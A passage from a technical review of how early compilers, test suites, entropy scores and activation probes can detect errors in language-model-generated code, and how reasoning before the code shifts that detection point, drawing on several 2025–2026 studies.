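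These percentages are calculated over all alarms, not over all good code. Suppose a judge flags 20 bad lines and 10 out of 1,000 good ones. A third of its alarms are false, but it has flagged only 1 percent of the good lines. The figures therefore don't give the false-alarm rate that a detection point requires.

The test for a false positive also favors the rejected code. Wang and colleagues count a rejection as a mistake if at least one of 100 completions passes, and a fragment with only a 5 percent chance of leading to a correct program has a 99 percent chance of producing at least one that does. Most people would gladly abandon code with a 5 percent chance of recovery, so some of these false positives were probably sensible decisions.

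### How far reasoning postpones the first check

None of these four experiments compares the same model with and without reasoning. They also differ in whether the models reasoned and in how the measurements treat any reasoning tokens.

| Experiment | Reasoning before the code | Treatment of reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues | None visible; no setting given for hidden reasoning | Left out, since positions refer to the file |
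| Zhou and colleagues | Qwen models were non-reasoning versions | The token budget covers all output |
| Sun and colleagues | One of seven models, DeepSeek-Reasoner | Not reported separately |
| Wang and colleagues | No reasoning step described | None to count |

The Rust translation prompt asked the models to "think step-by-step", but it also required the answer to start with the file name and the opening of a code block, so the models could not write out any reasoning before the code. The DeepSeek-Reasoner results also provide little evidence on whether reasoning delays error detection. Its average total times were shorter than those of DeepSeek-V3.2 on all four of EAGER's benchmarks, so either it reasoned briefly or differences in speed hid the time it spent reasoning.

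The effect of reasoning on these tools still follows fairly directly, since none of them has anything to check until the code begins. If the model first writes R tokens of reasoning and then C tokens of code, and the tool catches an error after a fraction f of the code, the alarm comes at

token R + f·C, or a share (R + f·C) / (R + C) of the response

If a tool detects an error a third of the way through a 900-token file, detection comes at token 300 in direct generation, or 33 percent of the way through the response. With 450 tokens of reasoning before the code, it comes at token 750, or 56 percent, and with 4,500 tokens of reasoning, at token 4,800, or 89 percent. The tool detects the error at the same point in the code each time, so stopping there always saves 600 tokens. That is two thirds of the direct response but only a ninth of the longest one. When a model reasons at length, checking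 code as it appears can therefore save only a small part of the total computation.

This calculation holds f fixed. In practice, the composition effect could move the average error earlier or later in the code, and these experiments don't show which.

Reasoning may also make repair harder, because rolling back the code doesn't correct an earlier mistake in the reasoning. Even when the mistake is in the code, repair may be harder if the fix lies away from the lines the compiler flagged. Zhou and colleagues found that their method rescued 50 percent of failed Rust translations when the fix lay on those lines, but only 30 percent when it lay elsewhere, though these groups contained just 12 and 27 programs.

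### Checking drafts before the reasoning ends

A system can get something checkable sooner by asking the model partway through its reasoning to write down what it has so far. Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues (2026) build a general method on this idea in *interwhen*. In their experiments on puzzles and code, the system copies the running model after every 40 paragraph breaks in the reasoning. It uses a separate prompt to have the copy extract something a verifier can check, while the original carries on reasoning. For a programming task, the copy could extract a draft program, and Bhat and colleagues mention the compiler as a natural verifier for code.

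The verifier returns true, false or unknown. If it finds a violation, the system discards everything the model wrote after the copy was made, inserts the feedback (sometimes after a word such as "Wait") and lets the model continue from there. After five unsuccessful corrections, the system returns "No solution". If there is no violation, the original model continues without stopping.

Bhat and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, a reasoning model, on the code-writing part of VERINA, a benchmark for verifiable code generation. With up to four attempts for each method, accuracy was 76.5 percent when verifiers checked the model's work during its reasoning and 64.0 percent when the same verifiers checked only finished answers.

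This is good evidence that a verifier for finished code can be useful before the reasoning ends. But the comparison measures accuracy, not how many tokens earlier the system caught each error. A mistake could also go unexamined for quite a while, since there are 40 paragraph breaks between checks.

The model may finally write a different program from the draft that was checked, so the final answer still needs its own check even if the draft passes. A failed draft doesn't always mean the model made a mistake, because the copy may have introduced the error while turning a loose description into code. Bhat and colleagues found extraction errors in only 0.04 percent of the states in a maze task, but reading off a position in a maze is probably much easier than writing out a half-planned program.

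Interrupting a model that would have corrected itself can do harm, as a simple calculation in the paper makes clear. At each step the reasoning is either on track or off track. Let δ be the chance that it goes off track and γ the chance that it recovers unaided. In the long run, it is on track for a share γ/(γ + δ) of the time. With a verifier, the share becomes

b / (1 − a + b), where a = β′(1 − δ) + (1 − β′)φ_safe and b = βφ_fix + (1 − β)γ

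Here β is the probability that the verifier flags reasoning that is off track, and β′ is the probability that it does not flag sound reasoning. Feedback corrects off-track reasoning with probability φ_fix, and sound reasoning stays sound after unnecessary feedback with probability φ_safe.

Suppose that at each step a model on track has a probability δ = 0.1 of going wrong, and a model off track has a probability γ = 0.2 of recovering unaided. A verifier catches 80 percent of bad states but also flags 10 percent of good ones. Its feedback repairs a bad state 60 percent of the time and leaves a good state intact 80 percent of the time. This verifier raises the share of time the model is on track from 67 to 83 percent. But if the model recovers unaided 60 percent of the time, the same verifier lowers that share slightly, from 85.7 to 84.5 percent. The better a model is at correcting its own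 reasoning, the lower an early verifier's false alarm rate must be for it to help.

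## Experiments that compare code written with and without reasoning first

One way to settle the question would be to run one verifier on increasingly long prefixes of responses to the same coding tasks, with and without reasoning, and plot its accuracy against prefix length. Nobody appears to have published this experiment. Several groups have run the same models both ways and measured related quantities, such as how uncertain the model is early on, how soon a correct answer becomes reachable, or how long the response gets. Their results narrow down where a delay could arise, but none of these studies measures when a verifier can first detect an error.

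### Uncertainty in the opening tokens

*Structural Anchors and Reasoning Fragility* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest comparison. It used 210 tasks from MHPP (Mostly Hard Python Problems) and 298 from BigCodeBench, whose tasks use common software libraries. One prompt allowed only a single block of code, with no explanation. The other asked for a section headed "Pseudocode" and then the code, so the reasoning was much shorter than the thousands of tokens a reasoning model may write.

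Two responses printed in the paper contain errors, only one of which is visible in the pseudocode. The task is to order jobs that each have a start time and a processing time, always choosing the shortest job that is waiting. In one response, the pseudocode puts every job into a queue sorted by processing time and ignores the start times, so a short job that arrives at minute 10 would run before a long one that arrives at minute 0. A careful reader could reject this plan before the code begins. The other response came after the researchers had scrambled some capital letters in the task description. Its pseudocode does consider start times, and the mistake appears only in the printed code, which never removes a finished job from the list, so the loop never ends. Liu and colleagues use the pair to show that small changes in wording can redirect a model's reasoning, and don't discuss these errors.

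Their test of early prediction used the model's own uncertainty instead of a reader. For each token, they computed the entropy

H_t = −Σ p_t(i) · log₂ p_t(i)

where p_t(i) is the probability that the model gives to the i-th token in its vocabulary. Entropy is 0 when the model is certain of the next token and 1 bit when it is split evenly between two. They also recorded the gap in probability between the two likeliest tokens. They then summarised both measures over the first 30 to 40 percent of each response and checked whether they predicted failure.

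This test used three models, but GPT-OSS-20B always reasons, so only DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B allow a comparison of prompts. Liu and colleagues describe the AUROC of the individual measures as roughly 0.55 to 0.60, but their results table gives 0.43 to 0.48, or 0.52 to 0.57 with the score reversed. If the table is correct, failing programs began with slightly less uncertainty than passing ones. None of the correlations with failure was statistically significant. A regression that combined several measures had a higher AUROC, 0.66 to 0.69.

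Liu and colleagues report similar patterns with and without reasoning, though they don't give separate AUROCs for the two prompts. The signal is too weak to conclude that reasoning doesn't delay detection. If the scores of passing and failing programs follow two bell curves of equal width, a verifier with an AUROC of 0.57 catches about 8 percent of failures at a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, while random alarms would catch 5 percent. Such a verifier doesn't catch half of the failures at that rate under either prompt, so there are no useful detection points to compare.

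The samples also seem to have been small, since the reported correlations and p-values fit a few hundred programs at most. With 300 programs, an AUROC is uncertain by about 0.07 in either direction, which is as large as the gap between the strongest single measure and guessing. One prompt could therefore have made failures noticeably easier to predict without the study detecting the difference.

The opening tokens may contain useful information even if entropy gives a weak result. Using a different model and benchmark, Klassert trained probes that reached an AUROC of 0.86 at the first token of the response. A stronger verifier might therefore detect a clear difference between the prompts in the same text where entropy shows none.

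Even a very high AUROC does not show how early errors can be detected if it is computed from whole responses. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) reports on 26 failures of the language model Apertus. A score based on entropy separated failed from sound responses with an AUROC of 0.9998, but it gave early warning of only about 4 percent of the failures, and its alarm typically came 530 tokens too late.

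### Hard tasks and bad attempts

Early signals may also reflect the difficulty of the task. If a model is uncertain on hard tasks and usually fails them, its uncertainty will predict failure across a benchmark even if it is no higher for bad attempts than for good ones at the same task. Both prompts use the same tasks, so this signal would look similar with and without reasoning even if reasoning delayed error detection.

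In *Continue or Restart?*, Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) analyzed 147,002 recorded runs of coding agents that tried to resolve issues in software repositories. They calculated AUROC over all runs and also over pairs of runs on the same issue, one successful and one not, to remove the effect of differences between issues. After 20,000 tokens, a small language model trained to predict failure had an AUROC of 0.50 on these pairs, no better than chance. In the largest of their four collections, 88 percent of the runs still going at that point had already executed tests, and 33 percent had edited code.

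These agents worked on much longer tasks than writing a single Python function, and the study did not compare agents with and without reasoning. The result is still a good reason to compare attempts at the same task, because otherwise a verifier that has only learned to recognise hard prompts will seem to detect errors at the first token.

Reasoning may also change how much the outcome depends on the task. When Liu and colleagues sampled Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on MHPP at the lower of two randomness settings, pseudocode raised the share of tasks solved in one attempt only slightly, from 26.2 to 27.6 percent, but raised the share solved at least once in ten attempts from 36.2 to 43.8 percent. The successes were therefore spread over more tasks, and more tasks passed on some attempts but failed on others. Under those conditions, a verifier that judges by the prompt alone would do worse, and a verifier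 would gain more from reading the response.

This pattern doesn't hold for every model. Pseudocode lowered CodeLlama-13B's single-attempt success on MHPP from 17.1 to 8.1 percent and GPT-5-mini's from 55.2 to 49.0 percent. The composition effect could therefore make the average detection point earlier for some models and later for others.

### When a right answer comes within reach

Wang and Zhu (2026), in *The Detection–Extraction Gap*, studied correct answers instead of errors. They cut finished responses at 10 percent intervals, from 10 to 90 percent of their length, and tested each prefix in two ways. In free continuation, the model continued from the prefix eight times, and the share of right answers estimated how likely it was to reach the right answer from that point. In forced answering, they added a phrase that announces the final answer, and the model had to answer immediately.

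The two tests give very different results. The model Qwen3-32B was run with its optional thinking mode on and given only 10 percent of the response to work from. At least six of its eight free continuations were right on 70 percent of the problems in MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, while forced answering succeeded on 34 percent. For the sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100, all eight free continuations reached the correct answer, −50, but the forced answer was 50.

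A verifier that judges unfinished reasoning by forcing an early answer would therefore reject many responses that would have ended up correct. Judging responses by the drafts that Bhat and colleagues extract partway through the reasoning carries a similar risk.

Wang and Zhu count a response as committed at the first checkpoint where enough free continuations are right. They average this point, as a share of the response's length, over the problems that the model solved at least once in four attempts. Multiplying that average by the average response length gives a rough position in tokens. The table shows this position for MATH-500 and for GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

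| Benchmark and model | Commitment with thinking | Commitment without thinking | Tokens with thinking | Tokens without thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, Qwen3-32B | 25% | 39% | about 720 | about 270 |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-8B | 27% | 48% | about 780 | about 330 |
| GPQA-Diamond, Qwen3-32B | 33% | 34% | about 2,040 | about 490 |
| GPQA-Diamond, Qwen3-8B | 37% | 38% | about 2,550 | about 610 |

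On MATH-500, the 32B model's responses averaged 2,878 tokens with thinking and 698 without. Thinking made the model commit after a smaller fraction of the response but after more tokens. On GPQA-Diamond, it committed after almost the same fraction of the response in both cases, but after about four times as many tokens with thinking.

The token figures are approximate because the average of a product generally differs from the product of the averages. Models commit to an answer later on harder problems and probably also write longer responses to them, so the true averages are likely to be somewhat higher in both modes. The comparison is also between long and short reasoning, since with thinking off the models still wrote about 700 tokens per mathematics problem, far more than they needed to state an answer.

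### Problems with the commitment measure

Some of the gap on MATH-500 may come from the definition of commitment. Wang and Zhu required at least six of eight continuations to be right with thinking on, but at least seven with thinking off. A model with a 90 percent chance of success from a given prefix would meet the first threshold 96 percent of the time and the second only 81 percent. The stricter rule makes the model look slower to commit with thinking off.

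Checking repeatedly has the opposite bias in both modes. Suppose the model's chance of solving a problem stays at 50 percent throughout the response. At any one checkpoint, the probability that six or more of the eight continuations are correct is 14 percent. Over nine checkpoints, the probability that this happens at least once is about 75 percent, so the response would probably count as committed at some point even though nothing in it had changed the odds.

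Qwen3-32B often did not need the prefix to reach the right answer. On the MATH-500 problems it could solve, a majority vote over eight fresh attempts was right 87.6 percent of the time, compared with 89.0 percent for continuations from the 10 percent prefix. Early commitment on these problems therefore mostly reflects how easy they were.

The results at the later checkpoints are doubtful for a different reason. With thinking on, the 32B model's rate of successful continuations on MATH-500 fell from 81 percent halfway through the response to 68 percent at the last checkpoint. Wang and Zhu suggest that additional reasoning disturbs an answer the model had already found, and for 29 problems they confirmed that the 8B model had reached the right answer and then overwritten it. But by the martingale property, the 32B model's average should have stayed near its accuracy of 82 percent, so the late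 continuations must have differed in some way from its normal output. One possible cause is the limit on their length, which Wang and Zhu set at twice the remaining length of the original response. Near the end, this limit leaves little room for a longer line of reasoning.

### The same measure on code

In an appendix, Wang and Zhu apply the method to HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python functions with tests. The models could already reach a correct program when they committed, on average 12 to 15 percent of the way through a response. Thinking delayed this point by less than 2 percentage points. The 32B model committed at 14.7 percent with thinking and 13.3 percent without, and the 8B model at 14.1 and 12.4 percent. They conclude that thinking adds less in programming because the model settles on an algorithm early and spends most of its tokens implementing it.

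The small difference may instead be a floor effect. The earliest checkpoint was at 10 percent, so no response could score lower, and the averages are only 2.4 to 4.7 points above that. Since any response that missed the first checkpoint scored at least 20 percent, the response must have committed by the first checkpoint on at least half of the problems in every condition, and on at least three quarters in one. If one mode typically made a correct program recoverable at 1 percent of the response and the other at 9 percent, both would score 10 percent.

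Evidence from mathematics suggests that a model could realistically commit that early. On 50 MATH-500 problems, Wang and Zhu added finer checkpoints, starting at 2 percent of the response, or about 60 tokens. Continuations from that first checkpoint were already correct 90 percent of the time. They did not run the finer checkpoints on code.

Equal shares of a response could also mean very different numbers of tokens, as they did on GPQA-Diamond. The appendix gives no response lengths for HumanEval, but *Does More Thinking Pay Off?* (Huang, Pang and colleagues, 2026) reports a median of about 3,300 reasoning tokens for the same 32B model on HumanEval Pro, a harder version of the benchmark. If a thinking-mode response were that long and a direct answer were 200 tokens, the first checkpoint, at ten percent, would come after 330 tokens in thinking mode and after 20 in the direct answer, regardless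 of when the model had settled on its program.

The biggest limitation for error detection is that the measure tracks successes. It excludes the tasks that a model failed on all four attempts (10 to 34 tasks, depending on the condition). A verifier could perhaps have flagged those failures from the start. On the remaining tasks, early commitment may even make failures harder to predict. Suppose two attempts at a task each have an 80 percent chance of passing after a tenth of the response, and one later fails because of an indexing bug. Both count as committed at the first checkpoint, where even an ideal verifier could not have told them apart. The figure of 85 to 88 percent therefore doesn't indicate how early a verifier could catch failing code.

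The pass rates suggest another problem with the HumanEval experiment. Qwen3-32B solved 64.6 percent of the tasks with thinking and 82.9 percent without. Wang and Zhu take this as a sign that long generation corrupts good plans, and report that stopping early raised the score with thinking to 78.2 percent. However, the same procedure raised the score without thinking to 90.2 percent, so part of the gain probably comes from sampling eight continuations. Huang and colleagues found that thinking improved the same model's results on HumanEval Pro, where long generation should do at least as much damage if Wang and Zhu are right. Some detail of Wang and Zhu's setup, such as a limit on output length, may have put the thinking mode at a disadvantage.

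### Running out of room

If output length is limited, reasoning before writing code can cause failure. With a limit of M tokens, a response with R tokens of reasoning and C tokens of code gets cut off when R + C exceeds M, even if the code alone would have fit.

Ghoshal, Basak and colleagues (2026), in *Think Less, Code Better*, measured this in small models with a limit of 512 tokens. Their chain-of-thought prompt added a single comment to the task, "# Think step by step before implementing". They counted an output as truncated if it reached the limit without a complete block of code. On HumanEval, they obtained these results:

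| Model | Average tokens, direct | Average tokens, with the comment | Truncated, direct | Truncated, with the comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, base | 317 | 253 | 48.2% | 38.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, instruct | 227 | 339 | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, instruct | 169 | 171 | 0.6% | 0.0% |

An instruct model is a base model with extra training to follow instructions. For the Qwen instruct model, the comment lengthened the average output by 112 tokens and reduced the share of tasks solved from 64.6 to 49.4 percent. Every truncated output failed, and Ghoshal and colleagues estimate that truncation accounts for about 5 of the 15 points lost. The pass rate among complete outputs also fell, from 67 to 52 percent, so most of the loss had another cause.

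In the base model, the same comment shortened the output and raised the share of tasks solved from 9.8 to 23.2 percent. Ghoshal and colleagues suggest that a base model finishes sooner because it treats the comment as the kind of documentation that often precedes code. With the shorter output, a compiler or test suite would receive the complete program about 64 tokens earlier on average. Chain-of-thought prompting does not necessarily delay even these verifiers, because the model may not write any reasoning when instructed to.

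The harm to the instruct model disappeared in larger versions. With the comment, the share of tasks solved went from 84.1 to 83.5 percent at 7 billion parameters and from 84.1 to 86.6 percent at 14 billion. Neither change is statistically significant. The 512-token limit also seems to have affected the 14-billion-parameter model less. Of its outputs with the comment that reached the limit, 71.7 percent already contained a complete block of code.

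Ghoshal and colleagues did not measure when a verifier could have detected the failures, but truncation would affect such a comparison considerably. In the small Qwen instruct model, truncated outputs made up about 4 percent of failures without the comment and 17 percent with it. A test suite can't fail these outputs until they reach the token limit, but a much simpler verifier could predict many of the failures by counting tokens. If a model typically needs 200 tokens for its code and is still writing prose at token 400 of 512, it is unlikely to finish, and the simpler verifier could flag it more than 100 tokens before the limit. Reasoning would therefore have added failures that the two verifiers detect at different points, and excluding truncated responses, as Klassert did, would hide this difference.

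By the first few layers of each small model, linear probes that Ghoshal and colleagues trained could detect with over 90 percent accuracy whether the prompt contained the comment. A single correctness probe trained on both kinds of response could therefore also base its predictions on the prompt. For the Qwen instruct model, it could predict more failures whenever it detected the comment, without finding an error in any program.

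### How much of the reasoning the program needs

Huang and colleagues avoided tight limits and compared Qwen3-32B with thinking on and off over five runs. They tested it on HumanEval Pro and MBPP Pro, in which a model must solve a simple problem and then reuse its solution in a harder one, and on BugsInPy, a collection of real bugs from Python projects.

| Benchmark | Solved without thinking | Solved with thinking | Median reasoning tokens | Runs with a significant difference |
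|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval Pro | 71.1% | 76.5% | 3,318 | 2 of 5 |
| MBPP Pro | 68.1% | 69.5% | 2,221 | 0 of 5 |
| BugsInPy | 3.5% | 7.9% | 3,469 | 4 of 5 |

The improvements are modest given the several thousand extra tokens. An earlier paper, *A Study on Thinking Patterns of Large Reasoning Models in Code Generation* (2025), also found that turning on reasoning barely affected correctness in Qwen3 models.

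Similar pass rates don't imply similar errors. *IndustryCode* breaks down the failures of the model Doubao-1.6 on industrial programming tasks. Thinking reduced reasoning failures from 11.8 to 0.8 percent but raised syntax errors from 4.4 to 9.4 percent and misinterpretations of the problem from 15.0 to 30.4 percent. A program based on a misreading can still compile, unlike one with a syntax error, but someone reading the reasoning might notice the misreading near the beginning.

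In one example from Huang and colleagues, Qwen3-32B wrote 7,430 tokens of reasoning before a correct 12-line function of 103 tokens. A compiler that checked only the final code could not have started until almost 99 percent of the response had been generated. However, the whole function had already appeared in the reasoning 211 tokens before the reasoning ended.

One experiment tested how much of the reasoning matters by having Qwen3-32B write a program, with thinking off, from only the first 25, 50 or 75 percent of a stored trace. The table shows the results for Qwen3-32B's own traces. The scores without any reasoning come from the separate five-run experiment.

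| Reasoning kept | HumanEval Pro | MBPP Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.1% | 68.1% |
| First 25% | 72.0% | 67.9% |
| First 50% | 74.2% | 69.5% |
| First 75% | 76.2% | 69.3% |
| All | 76.8% | 70.1% |

Huang and colleagues found no significant loss from discarding half of a trace. But their test detected the benefit of the entire trace on HumanEval Pro in only two of five runs, so it could easily miss the loss of half. On that benchmark, the averages suggest a gradual gain, with most of the benefit coming after the first quarter. The pattern varied with the model that wrote the reasoning. The first quarter of a trace from R1-Distill-Qwen-32B yielded 76.4 percent, compared with 78.7 percent for the full trace. For QwQ-32B, the figures were 72.4 and 79.3 percent.

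Huang and colleagues' scores rise with the length of the prefix, whereas Wang and Zhu found that the model can usually reach a correct program from the first tenth of a response. The results differ mainly because Wang and Zhu let the model continue reasoning after the cut, so it could still work out whatever was missing. Huang and colleagues made it write the program immediately, which is closer to forced answering, so a shorter prefix left it with less reasoning to use. Their scores don't measure how well a verifier could predict, from the same prefix, whether the original response would pass.

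The experiment gives an idea of when code first becomes available to check. One of the rules for cutting a trace made the cut a small margin after the first complete function with a return statement. On the two code-writing benchmarks, this kept an average of 54 to 69 percent of the reasoning, depending on the model and benchmark. For Qwen3-32B on HumanEval Pro, it kept 61 percent, or roughly the first 2,000 tokens of a typical 3,300-token trace. The first draft may come somewhat earlier, because the rule ignored the first 15 percent of each trace and kept the whole trace when it found no function.

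A verifier that tested drafts inside the reasoning could therefore start about 1,300 tokens before the final code, though still far later than in direct generation. Programs written from traces cut at the first draft passed 73.8 percent of the time, compared with 76.8 percent for the full traces. If that difference is real, the model would have corrected some of the errors in first drafts by itself.

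## Predictions read from the model's internal states

A probe, unlike a compiler or test suite, can predict errors as soon as the model has processed the prompt. Chain-of-thought prompting therefore can't delay a probe's first prediction, though it could delay the first informative one. Much of the evidence suggests that early predictions mainly reflect task difficulty and provide little information about whether a particular attempt will fail.

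### Training and testing a probe

Di Cicco tested forecasts made from the prompt alone, using Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small model without a reasoning mode, and 444 programming problems from LiveCodeBench. Each of the model's 36 layers produces 2,560 numbers at the last token of the prompt, and Di Cicco recorded those from the top eight layers. The model then wrote one program per problem, and 40.1 percent of the programs passed the benchmark's tests.

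The probe is a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of these numbers into a probability:

P(pass) = σ(w · h + b)

Here *h* is the list of activations, and training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. Di Cicco first compressed the activations, keeping 95 percent of their variation. With 2,560 numbers per task and only about 355 training tasks, a probe could fit almost any labels, even random ones, so it has to be judged on tasks it wasn't trained on. Di Cicco trained the probe on 80 percent of the tasks, tested it on the rest, and repeated this for 50 random splits. Di Cicco also chose the layer using only the training tasks, because picking the layer that did best on the test tasks would have inflated the result.

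A probe can find information in a model's activations that the model may not use. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Brewing into Resolution*, compared what a probe can read with what the model can use, on short Python programs whose output is a single digit. At each layer, they trained a probe to read the correct digit from the activations. They also copied those activations into a second run, whose prompt left out the program, and checked whether the model's remaining layers could produce the digit. When both methods eventually worked in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the probe succeeded an average of 10.7 layers earlier.

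Likewise, a readable sign of failure in a model's internal states is no reason to expect that the model will correct itself. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, used a probe to find a signal of success or failure in a model with 2.6 billion parameters. Attempts to exploit the signal during generation, such as pushing the activations in the direction that the probe associates with success, did not improve the model's answers. A verifier can work even if the model does not use the signal, because it needs only the correlation between the signal and success or failure.

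### Forecasts before the first token

Di Cicco's probe reached an AUROC of 0.881 on tasks it had not seen. Prompt length alone gave 0.657, and more flexible models of prompt length did no better. To remove the influence of length, Di Cicco fitted a straight line relating each activation to prompt length, subtracted the fitted values and retrained the probe. The AUROC fell only to 0.842.

If the probe's scores follow bell curves, as assumed for the entropy scores, an AUROC of 0.881 means the probe would catch about 51 percent of failures at a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. The detection point for about half of the failures would therefore come before the model had written anything. With the influence of length removed, the probe would catch about 41 percent.

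However, length is only one sign of difficulty. Suppose half the tasks in a benchmark are easy and half are hard, and a model passes 75 percent of the easy ones and 5 percent of the hard ones. The overall pass rate is 40 percent, as in Di Cicco's experiment. A probe that only sorted tasks into easy and hard would have an AUROC of 0.86, without any information about what might go wrong in a given attempt.

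A probe at the last token of the prompt gives every attempt at a task the same score, because every attempt starts from the same prompt and so has the same activations at that point. The best score it can give is V₀, the model's chance of passing that task. If that chance is one half, the score doesn't help predict whether any particular attempt will pass. Di Cicco sampled only one program per task, so the data don't show on how many tasks the model would have passed some attempts and failed others.

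Difficulty here means difficulty for a particular model. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained similar probes on mathematics problems and LiveCodeBench. They found that the activations encode a notion of difficulty that differs systematically from human judgements and varies with how the model generates its answers. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, reports that the signal from Lugoloobi and colleagues' probes also declined at larger reasoning budgets, possibly because long reasoning leaves more of the outcome undecided at the start. If that also holds for code, a verifier would have to read further to reach the same accuracy, which would be a real delay. But the signal could also have declined because the model used the extra reasoning to solve the tasks whose failure was easiest to predict, which would be another instance of the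 composition effect.

### Comparing attempts at the same problem

Comparing only attempts at the same problem, as Srinivasan and colleagues did with coding agents, removes the effect of difficulty. Bulut shows why the usual AUROC doesn't, by separating pairs of responses to the same problem from pairs that span two problems:

AUROC = λ · AUROC_same + (1 − λ) · AUROC_different

Here λ is the share of pairs that come from the same problem. With one response per problem, as in Di Cicco's experiment, λ is zero. A score that depends only on the problem has an AUROC_same of exactly 0.5, because it ties on every pair from the same problem.

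Sampling several responses to each problem doesn't help much if the researcher still pools all the pairs. Klassert drew ten responses to each LiveCodeBench problem, but the test set contained about 211 problems, so at most about 1 percent of the pairs contained two responses to the same problem. The samples could support the stricter test, but the thesis reports only pooled results.

In mathematics, the stricter test has overturned David's (2025) interpretation of an early result. In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, David gave Qwen3-8B 750 easy and 750 hard problems with reasoning turned on. A probe reached an AUROC of 0.84 after only four reasoning tokens, which David took as evidence that the model assesses its own chances of success early.

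The model solved 85.1 percent of the easy problems and 32.1 percent of the hard ones, so a probe that only told the two groups apart would have scored about 0.77. A 512-token limit may also have helped the probe. It cut off 566 of the 1,500 responses, and some of those may have failed only for that reason.

Bulut reproduced David's result with another reasoning model, using 128 problems with 256 responses each. After four tokens, the probe's pooled AUROC was 0.849. On the 22 problems with a sufficient mix of right and wrong answers, its AUROC for ranking responses to the same problem was 0.496, and it was indistinguishable from chance at all ten positions tested, up to token 512. Ignoring the response's text and scoring it by how often the model solved the same problem in its other 255 attempts gave a pooled AUROC of 0.981.

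The probe might have failed because its training rewarded recognising hard problems. Bulut therefore trained another probe after subtracting each problem's average activations. The new probe was still at chance after four tokens, and its average AUROC peaked at 0.556 after 32. Three problems accounted for most of the signal. In two of them, the wrong responses were four to six times shorter than the right ones because the model had answered without reasoning. Early signs of a bad attempt therefore exist, but they were rare in this model.

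Kirin found a stronger signal on synthetic logic questions. A probe reading the first 48 tokens of reasoning, before the response had stated any answer, ranked the correct response above an incorrect one to the same question 74 percent of the time. This result comes from 73 held-out pairs, so the margin of error is about 10 percentage points. The test gave no clear result on grade-school mathematics or on a second version of the model.

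For code, the same-task comparisons cover finished programs. Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues (2025), in *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, compared activations for correct and incorrect solutions to the same task and used the difference to rank new candidates. On HumanEval, choosing the top-ranked program improved the pass rate by 21.3 percent on average, compared with 17.7 percent for the best existing ranking method. Task difficulty can't explain this improvement, since all the candidates answer the same task. However, *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) describes the signal as sensitive to variation in the data and suggests that the method may have captured incidental differences between programs.

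Nobody appears to have run this test on probes of unfinished code. To measure a delay, an experimenter would sample perhaps 50 responses per task with reasoning and 50 without, and train a separate probe for each prompt and position. The analysis would include only tasks with both passing and failing responses under each prompt, because otherwise the composition effect could be mistaken for a change in timing.

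### How predictions change as the text grows

In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Matthes and colleagues (2025) used probes to predict, throughout the chain of thought, whether a model's final answer would be correct. They tested Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three sets of mathematics problems and balanced the data so that half of the answers were correct, making chance accuracy 50%. The table gives the probes' accuracy before the model wrote anything and after it had finished.

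| Problems | Llama, before | Llama, after | Mistral, before | Mistral, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad | 76.4% | 75.9% | 71.8% | 75.9% |
| School exams | 69.1% | 70.9% | 67.1% | 71.4% |
| Algebra, multiple choice | 60.0% | 69.4% | 64.7% | 80.2% |

On the Olympiad problems, the probe was no more accurate after Llama's whole response than after the question alone. Afzal and colleagues suggest that the model encodes the key information early, in which case a verifier would gain little by waiting. But a complete response determines the outcome, so an ideal verifier would always be right at that point. The probe was still wrong on a quarter of finished answers, so it missed information that was available. Its flat accuracy is therefore better evidence of the probe's limits than of when the outcome became predictable.

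Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, split reasoning models' chains of thought into passages that each end in an intermediate answer, and trained probes to predict whether that answer would be right. For an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, the probes' accuracy was about 65 percent a tenth of the way through a passage, 69 percent halfway, 74 percent just before the end and 79 percent at the answer. In this study, waiting improved accuracy, but much of the improvement came in the last few sentences.

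A second probe, trained on a related model without training in long reasoning, performed much worse. The two probes read finished answers from differently trained models, so this comparison doesn't show whether reasoning makes failures predictable sooner.

Stopping the reasoning when a probe judged an intermediate answer likely to be correct cut token use by up to 24 percent without reducing accuracy. The models had kept reasoning after reaching answers that the probe could identify as correct, another case in which they did not fully use information in their internal states.

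Klassert's results allow a similar look at code. The thesis reports these AUROCs on LiveCodeBench, with a separate probe for each position:

| Model | First token | First code token | Last code token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | 0.863 | 0.880 | 0.903 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.780 | 0.860 | 0.861 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 0.798 | 0.829 | 0.891 |
| Olmo 3.1 Instruct | 0.817 | 0.843 | 0.854 |

GPT-OSS-20B always reasons first, and nearly all of its improvement in AUROC came before the first code token. Reading the finished program added only 0.001. For this model, reasoning may delay the best prediction by the length of the reasoning, but that prediction is available before the code begins. Qwen3-Coder, which is not a reasoning model, had a higher AUROC at the first token and improved slightly more during the code. But the models differ in many other ways, so the table can't show how reasoning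 would affect either one.

Nemotron-3-Nano gained most while writing the code, but the table excludes the half of its responses that contained no program, often because it was still reasoning at the 4,000-token limit. All four models were much harder to predict on BigCodeBench, where the best single-token probes reached only 0.64 to 0.73.

Klassert then trained probes on activations from randomly chosen positions in a window at the end of the response. When the window covered the last 0.1 percent, the AUROC for GPT-OSS-20B on LiveCodeBench was 0.855. It fell to 0.798 for the last 5 percent and to 0.721 when the window began at the start of the code. For Qwen3-Coder, it fell from 0.905 to 0.820.

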